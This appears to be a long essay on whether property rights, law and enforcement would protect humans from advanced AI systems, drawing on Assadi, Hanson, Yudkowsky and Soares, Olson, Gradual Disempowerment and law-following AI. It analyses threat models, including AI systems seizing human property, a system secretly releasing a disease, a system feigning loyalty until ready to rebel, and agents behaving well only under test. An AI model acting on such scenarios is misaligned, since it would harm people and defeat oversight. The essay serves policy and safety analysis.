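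On this view, secure property is a focal point, a solution that people or agents settle on because each expects the others to do so. AI systems would respect human property as long as they owned things themselves and expected other AI systems to notice a theft, even if they did not like humans, trade with them or fear them.

Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't do this partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterward, so people everywhere would work and invest less.

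The other states would also gain very little. $1 trillion divided among about 340 million people is roughly $3,000 each, less than 1 percent of an average American's wealth. AI systems could have much more to gain, because humans currently own almost everything.

### How much fear it takes

Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth. If AI systems took it and divided it in proportion to what each already had, a system with 100 would end up with 100 / (1 − *h*). Let *p* be the added chance that the system later loses everything because the first taking made others more likely. On average, the system gains from the taking if

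(1 − *p*) / (1 − *h*) > 1, which simplifies to *p* < *h*.

If humans own 20 percent of all property, and AI systems seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns, a system with 100 units would end up with 125. If that system then faces a 10 percent risk of losing everything in a later seizure, it would have 112.5 units on average, so it gains from taking part. If the risk is 30 percent, the average is 87.5, and the system is better off leaving humans alone.

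The poorer humans are relative to AI systems, the less those systems need to fear losing their own property next for human property to be safe. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), another episode of Filan's podcast, Assadi predicts that AI systems will eventually own most property whatever people do, because they will earn more and invest it. By this calculation, that would make humans safer. The dangerous time is when AI systems are already strong enough to take property and humans still own most of it. If humans owned 90 percent, even an 80 percent chance of losing its own property next would not deter a system that cared only about its average wealth.

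### Short people, tall people and burglars

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009). When he asked his students what kind of robots they wanted, most preferred weak, stupid and short-lived ones. Hanson compared choosing robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't much care about the local people's values as long as the locals obey laws that protect retirees' savings. He thought humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots used the same law with humans as with each other.

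A day later, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explained why robots might keep to that law. He quoted his 1994 essay on uploads, which are computer emulations of human brains. The essay argued that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but blond people might be killed next, and nobody knows where it would end. The first attack would also make it easier to organize another. Hanson added that this deterrent works best for groups with friends and business partners throughout society, because they would hear early of a plan to attack them and could suggest a different victim.

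Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* relies more on the direct benefits of legal rights. An AI system whose only goal is to get paper clips might get more of them by earning money and buying them, if that were allowed, than by stealing and risking deactivation. A commenter answered that burglars would also stop sneaking around if people handed over their money. Some AI systems will still gain by secretly breaking the law, whatever it permits.

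The commenter's example was an AI system that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease that killed people, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. If it would lose everything when caught, releasing the disease would leave it with 1.2 times its original wealth on average. Barnett had cited James Fearon, a political scientist who argued that rational rivals can usually find a bargain that both prefer to war. The commenter replied that the bargain in this case would be a ransom, and that the AI system could demand another one five minutes later.

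The example is also a problem for Assadi, although he doesn't discuss it. The fear of being next protects humans only against thefts that other AI systems can see, and a disease that nobody traces to an AI system sets no precedent for taking property.

### Systems that choose to repay their makers

Assadi also argues that property rights would give developers a commercial reason to solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems want what people intend them to want. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to train and run, and will earn $3 billion in wages. If the system owns its wages, the developer recovers its costs only if the system chooses to hand over at least a third of them, so the developer has to build a system that wants to do so. Barnett had already pointed out that aligned systems could donate their income, so granting them rights would cost humans little.

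Developers already have some reason to align their systems, since a rebellion would hurt the developers too. But as Assadi told Filan, most of the harm would fall on other people, so each company does too little to prevent it. If systems owned their wages, a company that made its systems somewhat better aligned would collect somewhat more money.

Filan asked whether this was secretly a proposal to pause AI development, because few companies would pay for a system that might walk away. Assadi called it a conditional pause, which takes effect only if alignment is hard. Filan objected that developers who could make a system give away its wages could make it do anything else they liked, so they would not need property rights to keep people safe. Assadi expects the first systems to be easy to align, but he thinks values will drift as new systems replace old ones. Property rights would then protect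 people from systems that no longer cared about them.

Developers' incentive to align their systems is weaker than it looks, because a system planning to rebel would also pay its developer until it was ready. A system loyal to its developer could also be dangerous to everyone else. Assadi suggests letting developers keep a share of each system's income as a compromise, but if the law guaranteed them a third in this example, they would recover their costs without aligning their systems.

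### What the Bolsheviks took

The main historical evidence for Assadi's premise is War Communism, the Bolshevik government's policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. The government nationalized industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned most private trade. The table shows estimates of economic output in these years from Harrison and Markevich (2012), *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, as percentages of the 1913 level, within the later Soviet borders.

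| Year | Agriculture | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 80 | 73 | 78 | 77 |
| 1918 | 61 | 31 | 74 | 47 |
| 1919 | 53 | 17 | 49 | 41 |
| 1920 | 50 | 17 | 44 | 41 |
| 1921 | 45 | 16 | 49 | 37 |
| 1922 | 54 | 22 | 54 | 43 |

Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent. That is about right for large-scale industry, although its output had already fallen about a quarter by 1917, mostly before the Bolsheviks took power.

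There was also a civil war, which could explain much of the collapse. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, think confiscation did more damage than the fighting. Output fell fastest in 1918, before the fiercest battles, and mostly in the sectors the government nationalized first. Between 1917 and 1919, the area peasants sowed fell by a fifth in provinces with fighting, but also by 12 percent in provinces without any. After the fighting died down, the economy did not recover until the government had restored private trade. Harrison and Markevich add that there is still no definitive study of the subject.

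The confiscations also spread, as Hanson's short people would have feared. Peasants gained at first, because their village organizations received much of the aristocracy's and the church's land. But by the summer of 1918, the government was taking the peasants' grain, and by November 1920, it had nationalized workshops with one or two workers.

But this only partly supports the premise. Peasants grew less because the government took their crops, and there is little sign that they had stopped work out of sympathy or alarm when it robbed the aristocrats. The Bolsheviks were also hostile to private property itself, whereas AI systems that robbed humans to enrich themselves would presumably want to keep what they took. War Communism shows how much damage it does to take from nearly everyone. If robbing humans halved the value of all property, including what the robbers took, it would be unprofitable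 unless humans owned more than half of everything. But it is harder to learn from Russia whether robbing one group would reduce the value of everyone else's property.

### Monks and landlords

In the 1530s, Henry VIII seized the property of England's monasteries, and the Crown quickly sold much of it. *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) estimates that the monasteries held about a third of all land. It compares some 15,000 parishes and finds that those with former monastic land later did better. By the 1830s, the share of workers in farming was about 15 percent lower in these parishes than in others. On average, 4 percent of parishes had a textile mill, and those with former monastic land were one percentage point more likely to have one.

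The monasteries could not legally sell their land, so the seizure put it on the market for the first time. Much less of this land was also under the perpetual fixed-rent leases that discouraged investment elsewhere. Heldring and colleagues compare parishes within England, so they could not detect a loss of confidence that affected every parish equally. Still, nothing like the Russian collapse followed.

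The takings spread at first. In 1536, Parliament dissolved only monasteries with an income below £200 a year, and it praised the larger ones in the same act. The larger ones were gone by 1540, and in 1547 the Crown took the chantries, which were endowments for priests to pray for the dead. Catholics later faced arbitrary seizures and higher taxes, according to Heldring and colleagues. The abbot of a large monastery should therefore have worried in 1536, but a Protestant squire who bought monastic land had much less to fear, because the takings mostly stopped at a religious boundary that everyone could see.

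Japan, South Korea and Taiwan broke up landlords' estates in the decade after the Second World War. Japan's government, under American occupation, bought all the farmland that absentee landlords rented out and sold it cheaply to tenants. It paid the landlords in bonds that inflation soon made almost worthless. Taiwan let landlords keep about 3 hectares of medium-quality rice land and paid for the rest with crop-linked bonds and shares in state companies. Factories, shops and small farms stayed in private hands, and all three economies grew rapidly over the following decades. The growth had many causes, but investors evidently did not conclude that their own property would be taken next.

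In Russia, the government took property from producers, and no owner could tell where the seizures would stop. In England and East Asia, governments took property mainly from owners who collected rent, and it went to new private owners who had every reason to defend the transfer. Everyone else could see that they were not targets.

Humans in Assadi's future would resemble the landlords. They would collect income from assets that others ran, so AI systems could take their shares without interrupting any work. It is slightly reassuring that most of the landlords kept their lives, and that many kept some land or received some payment. But Assadi accepts that taking some of people's property can be economically rational, so his argument better explains why AI systems might not exterminate humans than why they would leave them rich.

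### One system that needs nobody

AI systems could also settle on a rule that protected their own property but not that of humans. Assadi considers three such focal points. In the first, a single AI system owns everything. Assadi agrees that property rights would offer no protection against a system that could defeat everyone and supply all its own needs, because it would have no other owners to worry about.

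How likely this is depends on whether progress would accelerate once AI systems improve their own software. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles twice, which allows even more research, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency rises by only half a doubling, and progress fades. Assadi thinks *r* has about an even chance of being above 1, the level above which progress accelerates. But he puts the chance of a runaway improvement at only 5 to 10 percent, because the supply of chips and new data could not grow as fast.

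He expects instead that for a long time AI systems will be better than people at some jobs and worse at others, so they will get used to owning things under human law. His examples from 2025, such as AI systems' trouble with booking flights, are quickly becoming outdated, and this period may be shorter than he assumed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, are less confident that there will be many systems. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that one system might use an early breakthrough to dominate the rest. Several systems might also build a joint successor to pursue a mix of their goals, or merge their minds to avoid wasting resources on competition. They say the number of systems is hard to predict, but think it is a bad sign if a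 plan needs many of them.

### Systems that can read each other's minds

In Assadi's second alternative, only the systems best at coordinating keep property. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have ways of making deals that humans can't use. Two systems might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. They might also supervise the building of a third system that both trusted. Humans could not tell a fair design for such a system from one that would cheat them.

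Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements, for two reasons. One is hidden information, since a party often can't prove its strength without giving away an advantage. The other is the commitment problem Goldstein described, in which a party can't bind its future self. Exchanging code would help only a little, because neural networks are hard to understand even for the systems that run on them. One side could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer, and a less skilled side might not find it.

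These are good reasons to think that AI systems would still need property rules among themselves, but not that those rules would cover humans. Two systems that distrusted each other could agree to leave each other's data centers alone without agreeing to do the same for people's houses.

Assadi uses Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on the beach to explain why AI systems would include humans in a shared property system. Amazon is far better at organizing people and money, and the man could not understand most of its methods, but Amazon does not rob him. Both developed under the same property system, and he understands enough of it to take part. The comparison leaves out the police and courts, which could stop Amazon if it tried to rob him.

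### Conquerors who left some property alone

Assadi thinks people exaggerate how much colonial powers took from weaker, less organized societies. Conquerors often found it easier to run a place through its existing owners and rulers. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, for example, and Assadi told Filan that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. The Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture, but an adviser persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead.

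Assadi admits that the United States took much more from Native Americans, but he argues that doing so was against its own interest. Thomas Jefferson had encouraged tribes to take up intensive farming, so that they would need less land and the government could acquire the rest. The Cherokees did so and set up a government modeled on the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties anyway. Assadi says this made other tribes less willing to negotiate and led to costlier wars.

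Even if he is right about the costs, the Cherokee case counts against his argument. The Cherokees and their neighbors had dealt with each other for generations, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. The Cherokees still lost the land. White Americans did not start to fear for their own farms, because everyone understood that the government had used race to decide whose land to protect.

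Assadi considers Tasmania the closest case to total expropriation. British settlers killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants in the early nineteenth century, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to an island. He attributes this to an enormous technological gap, the lack of a shared property system and the absence of any Tasmanian authority that could negotiate. The last point is doubtful, because in 1846 survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it.

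### Eggs from a hen

In Assadi's third alternative, AI systems keep their property simply because they are AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think this arrangement would arise naturally. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he might rob his neighbors. Similarly, an AI system could take from humans without alarming other AI systems. In the earlier calculation, *p* would then be close to zero, so almost any human wealth would be worth taking.

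They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. No one can predict when or how the arrangement would end, but the mice would surely not stay in charge. The comparison is a little unfair, because humans, unlike mice, can understand contracts and hire lawyers. But the pressure it illustrates would grow as AI systems became more capable.

Assadi answers that people can be divided in countless natural ways, few of which lead to war and fewer still to extermination. He expects alliances that mix humans and AI systems. He thinks AI systems would unite against humans if they were denied rights, and notes that slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people. This is a reasonable argument against treating all AI systems as property, but it gives weaker support to the claim that AI systems with rights would object to a theft that did not threaten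 them.

How people treat animals offers a rough test. Filan pointed out that animals understand not wanting to die, and that people who expect AI systems to surpass them could stop eating meat to set a better example. He thought vegetarians were more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. Assadi replied that animals don't respect such a norm themselves and that most people have never considered the matter, though he added that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again. One person's diet won't set a precedent for AI systems, which may be why so few people bother. But a single AI system deciding whether to join in robbing humans could also reason that its own choice won't set a precedent.

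### Who would expect to be next

Even if AI systems don't identify with humans, some might expect to become as useless as humans. Assadi imagined three kinds of AI system, A, B and C, each more capable than the last. Filan suggested that the others would spare the A systems, which still work, and rob only those who do nothing useful. Assadi answered that the A systems will one day be obsolete too, while still owning their savings, so a rule that lets others rob the useless would then apply to them.

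This reasoning fails if everyone knows that nobody will ever build anything better than C systems. C systems will never be obsolete, so this fear gives them no reason to spare the B systems. The B systems can foresee that sparing the A systems would not protect them, so they have no reason to do it, and by the same logic nobody has a reason to spare humans. Repeated trade has the same problem when the traders know which round is the last. Assadi doubts that such a final stage would ever be obvious, because changing fashions and ways of organizing companies could make even a perfectly engineered system obsolete.

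Assadi also argues that even systems safe from obsolescence would have a reason not to rob humans. Suppose they do 60 percent of the work and weaker systems do the other 40 percent. If the strong systems robbed humans, the weaker ones might stop working or demand higher pay. Filan replied that the strong systems could take the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker systems might wreck the computers first, and that some jobs would always suit small, cheap systems. But the weaker systems would take these risks for humans only if they saw the robbery as a threat to themselves, and they have good reason not to, because they are useful to the strong systems.

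Filan also warned that a single theft could start a chain reaction. Even if each AI system is very unlikely to rob humans, one of many might, and once one succeeds, the others have less left to protect. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that AI systems might police each other to prevent it. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if people follow his advice and perhaps twice that if they don't. He gave no calculation for either figure.

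### Where the line falls

The argument is strongest when there are many AI systems, growth is gradual and there is no easy way to single out humans. The number of systems matters less than how they divide power. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson's posts, points out that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organize a takeover far more easily than millions could. Even a million copies could act together with almost no organizing if they shared one goal.

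Gradual growth gives AI systems time to acquire property and come to depend on the institutions that protect it. It would also help if humans' share of wealth had fallen far before AI systems could take it by force. Humans could still be very well off, because a small share of a much larger economy might be worth more than everything they own today.

Keeping humans from standing out as a separate group is the hardest condition to meet. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that an obvious dividing line would let AI systems rob humans as a special case, without anyone expecting more robberies to follow. It recommends a wide variety of robots and human-robot combinations, and warns against separate laws for each group. Mixed ownership might also help, because a thief would have trouble taking only the human part if humans and AI systems held shares in the same companies through the same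 funds.

This conflicts with much of what courts need. A register that identifies AI agents also shows which owners are not AI agents. The duties that Salib and Goldstein would attach to AI rights, such as limits on self-improvement and privacy, would put AI systems under separate laws from the start. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by keeping one law of property and contract for everyone and limiting the special rules to dangerous capabilities.

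Even then, AI systems could easily single out humans by what humans need. They could respect every shareholding and still seize farmland for power plants, without setting a precedent that threatened their own computers.

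## Who holds the power to enforce the rules

An AI system trying to take a farm to build a power plant would need a court to approve the seizure, or police who would not interfere. Institutions that might restrain such a system, such as a register of agents or a court that awards damages, also depend on someone who will act when the system or its owner ignores them.

Some writers therefore conclude that property and contract will protect humans only while humans can enforce them. Rules bind when people who might break them expect a response, and that response has to come from people or machines that will act. Competition pushes firms and states to hand enforcement to AI systems, and the rules then serve whoever directs those systems.

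### From a broken rule to a response

A landlord who wants to evict a paying tenant usually goes to court instead of changing the locks, because the tenant could get a court order that the police would enforce. But most people also obey rules that nobody is enforcing. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that respect for the law's authority explained their obedience better than fear of getting caught. No state could police a population without that respect. Enforcement still matters for the minority who lack it, and for anyone who would break the law if the temptation were large enough. It is not yet clear whether powerful AI systems would belong to that minority.

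Unarmed people can also enforce limits on a ruler. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's government, and the armed forces waiting for them did not shoot. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth found that 53 percent of major nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. These campaigns work largely because people refuse to work, pay or shoot, and refusing achieves little if a machine can do the job instead.

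O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, doubt that governments could refuse to use such machines for long, because foreign competitors might use them. Officials may also need trusted AI systems to monitor private ones that humans can no longer evaluate unaided. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to treating the spread of a technology as inevitable, borrowing the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise required them to give up fairly little, because such decisions are extremely rare, but a state that refused to automate its tax audits or its air defenses would be at a disadvantage every day.

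Machines would also change who can stop an illegal order. Suppose a president needs ten regiments to close the legislature, and each commander independently has a 70 percent chance of obeying. All ten will obey in fewer than 3 percent of cases. If ten copies of one AI model command the regiments and all decide alike, the plot has a 70 percent chance of success, and whoever chose the model would hold the power to stop it that ten people used to share.

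A country could keep this power divided by having different agencies choose, train and control different systems, as many countries separate the army from the police. But this would not really divide the power if the agencies all rented their AI systems from one company. They would all depend on that company's honesty, just as the organizations in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town depended on a dishonest host.

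### Why a bandit might protect a farmer

For most of recorded history, people have lived under rulers they could not overpower, yet many of them kept some property. Mancur Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and keeps rivals out does better by taking a regular share, since people who keep part of their harvest will plant more. Olson's example was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord who taxed heavily but suppressed roving bandits. Most people in his territory preferred him to the roving bandits.

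Suppose a population would produce 100 units without taxes, and produces one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A ruler who takes 50 percent collects 25 units, the most he can get. If he takes 80 percent, people produce only 20 and he collects 16. He therefore stops at 50 percent out of self-interest alone. He will also build a road that costs 3 units and raises output by 10, because he collects 5 of the extra units.

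The ruler protects his subjects only as long as doing so raises his income. Suppose he spends 10 on clinics and schools that people need in order to work. Closing them would cost him 25 in taxes, so he keeps them open. Then suppose AI systems can do nearly all the same work, and people add only 4 to what the country would produce without them. His share of that is 2, so he gains 8 by closing the clinics and schools. He may close them even if he is far richer than before, unless he cares about his subjects or fears them.

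Even among humans, Olson did not expect a ruler's self-interest to protect property for long. If a ruler expects to lose power soon, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax he would collect from it before then. If a factory worth 100 yields 5 a year in tax, a ruler who expects ten more years in power will collect only 50 by leaving it alone. Olson observed that people could count on property and contract rights lasting for generations only in secure democracies.

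### How English kings came to be bound

Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied how England reached that point in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend them money, sold monopolies and dismissed judges who ruled against them. In 1672, Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt. In 1688, William of Orange invaded, James II fled, and Parliament gained control over taxes and much of the spending. A law of 1701 stopped the Crown from dismissing judges at will.

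Lenders seem to have responded to the settlement. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. It paid 14 percent interest on an early long-term loan in 1693 and about 3 percent by the 1730s. But Gregory Clark found in 1996 that the events of 1688 had no visible effect on the returns to land and other private assets, which suggests that most private property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades and rose and fell with its wars. The settlement's effect on interest rates is therefore uncertain. It is clearer that later monarchs had to work with Parliament, and that constraint is the part relevant to AI.

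English monarchs after 1688 had to keep to the rules because they needed money that only Parliament could grant, and because Parliament's side had already removed two kings, executing Charles I in 1649 and replacing James II in 1688. James had the larger army when William of Orange landed, but several of its officers defected, including John Churchill, one of his senior commanders. Weingast added another reason in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). The Tories supported the Crown while its abuses fell mainly on the Whigs. When James turned on the Tories as well, the two parties joined against him, and afterward they agreed in writing which acts they would both resist.

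AI could remove much of a government's dependence on its citizens. A government that owned profitable AI systems would have less need to ask a legislature for taxes, and an army of machines might not defect. Citizens could still agree on which acts to resist, but their resistance would hurt the government less. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) models a continuing contest in which the state and civil society both invest in power. States that stay in this contest develop the greatest capacity, more than despotic states that dominate their societies. On this view, no constitution permanently settles the balance of power. If AI made power much easier to build for the state than for its citizens, the citizens could fall behind without anyone repealing a law. AI may also help citizens organize and uncover abuses, so it is uncertain which side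 would gain more.

### States that need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control over their institutions even if no AI system rebels. People influence a state deliberately when they vote or protest. They also influence it by being needed, because a state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough people educated, healthy and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second influence because they have never seen a state without it.

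AI could make governments less dependent on their people. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue. If AI systems did most of the work, the government could collect most of its money from their owners or from the systems themselves, and would lose less by neglecting everyone else. Police officers and soldiers come from the population they control, and they can refuse orders. AI systems could take over their work and predict protests early enough for the government to prevent them. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, people might not understand it well enough to use it.

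Nobody has to intend this outcome, because each decision that leads to it can make sense to the people who make it. An agency that replaces its clerks saves money, and a state that automates its army keeps up with its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a common remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would shift the problem elsewhere, because people would rely on the state when it no longer needed them.

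Their closest real examples are rentier states, which live on oil or other revenue that does not come from taxing their citizens' work. Moore raised a similar concern in *Death Without Taxes* (1998) about governments that get most of their income from foreign aid. The evidence on oil is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did start to hinder transitions to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept more of the profits. Oil revenue seems most useful for keeping existing autocracies in power. A democracy that begins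 to live on AI profits may be in a better position than those autocracies, but oil states need human soldiers and officials, and a state with advanced AI might not.

Pensioners are a more everyday counterexample. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. This shows that political rights can outlast economic usefulness. But younger voters and officials have their own reasons to keep pensions going, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems running a government would not expect to become human.

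Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* considers only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose work or influence may organize, and conflict could slow or reverse the process. He also thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumor can cause a run on a healthy bank. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider resistance, but it predicts that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against it.

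Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out serious opposition is incomplete. But the effect of opposition depends on its timing. A strike by air traffic controllers works while planes need them, but would accomplish nothing after software had replaced them. If people expect to lose their bargaining power, they have good reason to use it early, for example to secure a legal right to a share of AI profits. They would still need some way to enforce that right later.

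### Shares and land without an army

People could hope to live on what they own after their work has lost its value. Assadi expects AI systems to respect that property to avoid endangering their own. If he is wrong, someone could take people's property, or people could keep legal title to it while what they own buys less and less.

Legal ownership can be worth little without enforcement. In the 2000s, the Russian government broke up Yukos, once the country's largest oil company. In 2014, an international tribunal ordered Russia to pay the company's main shareholders about $50 billion, but more than a decade later they were still trying to collect. They had some hope only because Russia owned assets in countries whose courts it did not control. If AI systems ran a company and ignored its human shareholders, those shareholders would likewise need a court to rule for them and someone to carry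 out the ruling. If the same developer's systems ran the company, the court and the police, the shareholders would have no independent body to enforce their rights.

An owner who does no work is also attractive to tax. In Olson's example, the ruler stopped at 50 percent because people worked less when he took more. Taxing rent does not reduce the amount of land, so a ruler who wanted only revenue could take nearly all the rent. Shares are somewhat safer as long as companies need new investors, because heavy taxes would deter them. Shares would lose some of that protection if AI systems or governments supplied most new capital.

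An owner with secure title could still become poor. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2018 chapter by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider the possibility that growing numbers of AI systems bid up the price of necessities beyond what humans can pay, and leave humans too weak to defend their property. Suppose a family lives on 100 a year from its investments and spends 40 on food and energy. If AI systems' demand for land and electricity triples those prices, the same purchases cost 120. The family still owns its investments, but the income from them no longer covers the same food and energy.

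Owning land would protect the family against this, because its rents would rise along with food prices, but land is the easiest asset to tax or seize. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Some aristocrats still stayed very rich. The Grosvenor family's fields west of London became Mayfair and Belgravia, and courts went on enforcing its leases. Humans might hope to lose influence but remain comfortable in the same way, although the Grosvenors could rely on police, judges and voters who belonged to the same society and mostly wanted property law to continue.

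### Law that many parties enforce

People can enforce rules without a central authority by boycotting those who break them. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models a legal order that works this way, and Greif thought the Maghribi traders punished wrongdoers by the same method. Suppose a supplier has ten customers whose future business is worth 1 each, and it can gain 5 by cheating one of them. If only the victim leaves, the supplier still comes out 4 ahead, but if six customers leave, it loses 1 and would have done better by being honest.

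The customers may all dislike cheating and still fail to act together, because they disagree about what counts as cheating. One might blame the supplier for a late delivery, while another blames the weather. Each hesitates to give up a useful supplier if the others are likely to stay. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, the essential legal institution is one that classifies acts as wrongful or not in a way everyone knows. It needs no police, because people can tell from its rulings when others will join them in punishing a wrongdoer. Their *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) gives medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as examples of legal order without a central enforcer. In another paper, summarized by Econlib, they argue that even a government cannot sustain the rule of law without a good deal of private enforcement.

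This could help humans who no longer control an army, but only if others join them. If three of the supplier's customers are human and seven are AI agents, the humans need at least three of the agents to help deter it. By Hadfield and Weingast's logic, the agents have reason to join if the same institution also protects them. That is another reason to keep one law for humans and AI systems. Human owners could also program their agents now to refuse business with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, since the agents in Tewolde and colleagues' games did not do this sort of thing well on their own.

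But people who jointly punish violations can exclude others from that protection, as the Cherokees' neighbors excluded them. White settlers in Gold Rush California enforced mining claims among themselves while driving Native Americans off the land and killing many of them. An institution run by AI systems could similarly keep order among those systems without protecting humans.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

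O'Keefe and colleagues would make the enforcers themselves obey the law. They distinguish two kinds of loyal agent. An AI henchman breaks the law whenever its principal, the person or body it works for, is likely to gain. A law-following AI serves its principal but refuses to do anything illegal. They think obeying the law matters most in government, where AI agents might issue warrants, fly drones or command soldiers.

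O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who insulted a guard, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him for violating a constitutional right, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner cannot sue it, because the federal statute allows suits only against a "person." In their example, the state's own law also makes the state immune from such suits, and the medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, so the prisoner gets nothing for the same injury. A legislature could change the rules on immunity, but O'Keefe and colleagues would also bar AI agents from such jobs unless the agents had proved to be rigorously law-following.

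The design could protect people better than human conscience does. In the ten-regiment example, suppose each copy of the AI model refuses illegal orders with 99 percent probability and all copies respond the same way. The plot then has a 1 percent chance of success, compared with nearly 3 percent under human commanders. But one person who can replace or retrain the model could raise the plot's chance of success to 100 percent. Control over the model's training and updates would therefore need at least as much protection as command of the army.

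Developers also can't yet guarantee that an agent will follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail to make agents do what anyone intends. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds precedents for giving an entity legal duties without making it a legal person, but worries that agents might obey the law during tests and break it when oversight weakens.

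O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an agent that follows the law should read a statute literally or according to its purpose. Someone has to choose, and the choice would apply to millions of decisions at once. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues also note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and suggest that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly.

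A ruler could try to change the law instead of breaking it. In March 1933, after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies, the German parliament met in a building filled with armed Nazis and passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. A law-following agent might have refused to help with the arrests or judged the vote invalid, but if it had accepted the vote, it would have enforced whatever the cabinet decreed. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to respect core parts of constitutional law. That would help against a crude seizure of power, but not if the ruler also controlled the court whose rulings the agents treated as final.

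### AI systems that write and enforce the law

Requiring AI systems to follow the law becomes circular if they also make the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes three roles that agents will combine. They are subjects of law in practice, because their conduct can comply with it or break it. They use law when they negotiate contracts or, eventually, go to court. They also help make and enforce it. In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance about water meters that ChatGPT had drafted, and some US federal judges have used AI to research and draft opinions.

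Kolt doubts that penalties alone will control very capable agents. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, humans may be unable to switch off an agent more capable than they are, and an agent's motives may be so unlike a person's that the threat of a penalty has no effect. He therefore sees promise in agents that treat the law as binding in itself, but he shares Hernandez Delgado's worry that agents may behave differently in tests than in actual use.

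An agent that helps write the rules could favor itself, for instance by drafting looser rules for the online payments it uses. Companies already lobby for rules that suit them, but they have to persuade human legislators, who can usually read what they are voting on. Kolt thinks AI systems might change rules faster than people could learn them, or write rules that people could not understand or follow. Many legal systems might also come to depend on a few underlying models, so that one model's bias would appear in statutes, judgments and decisions to prosecute.

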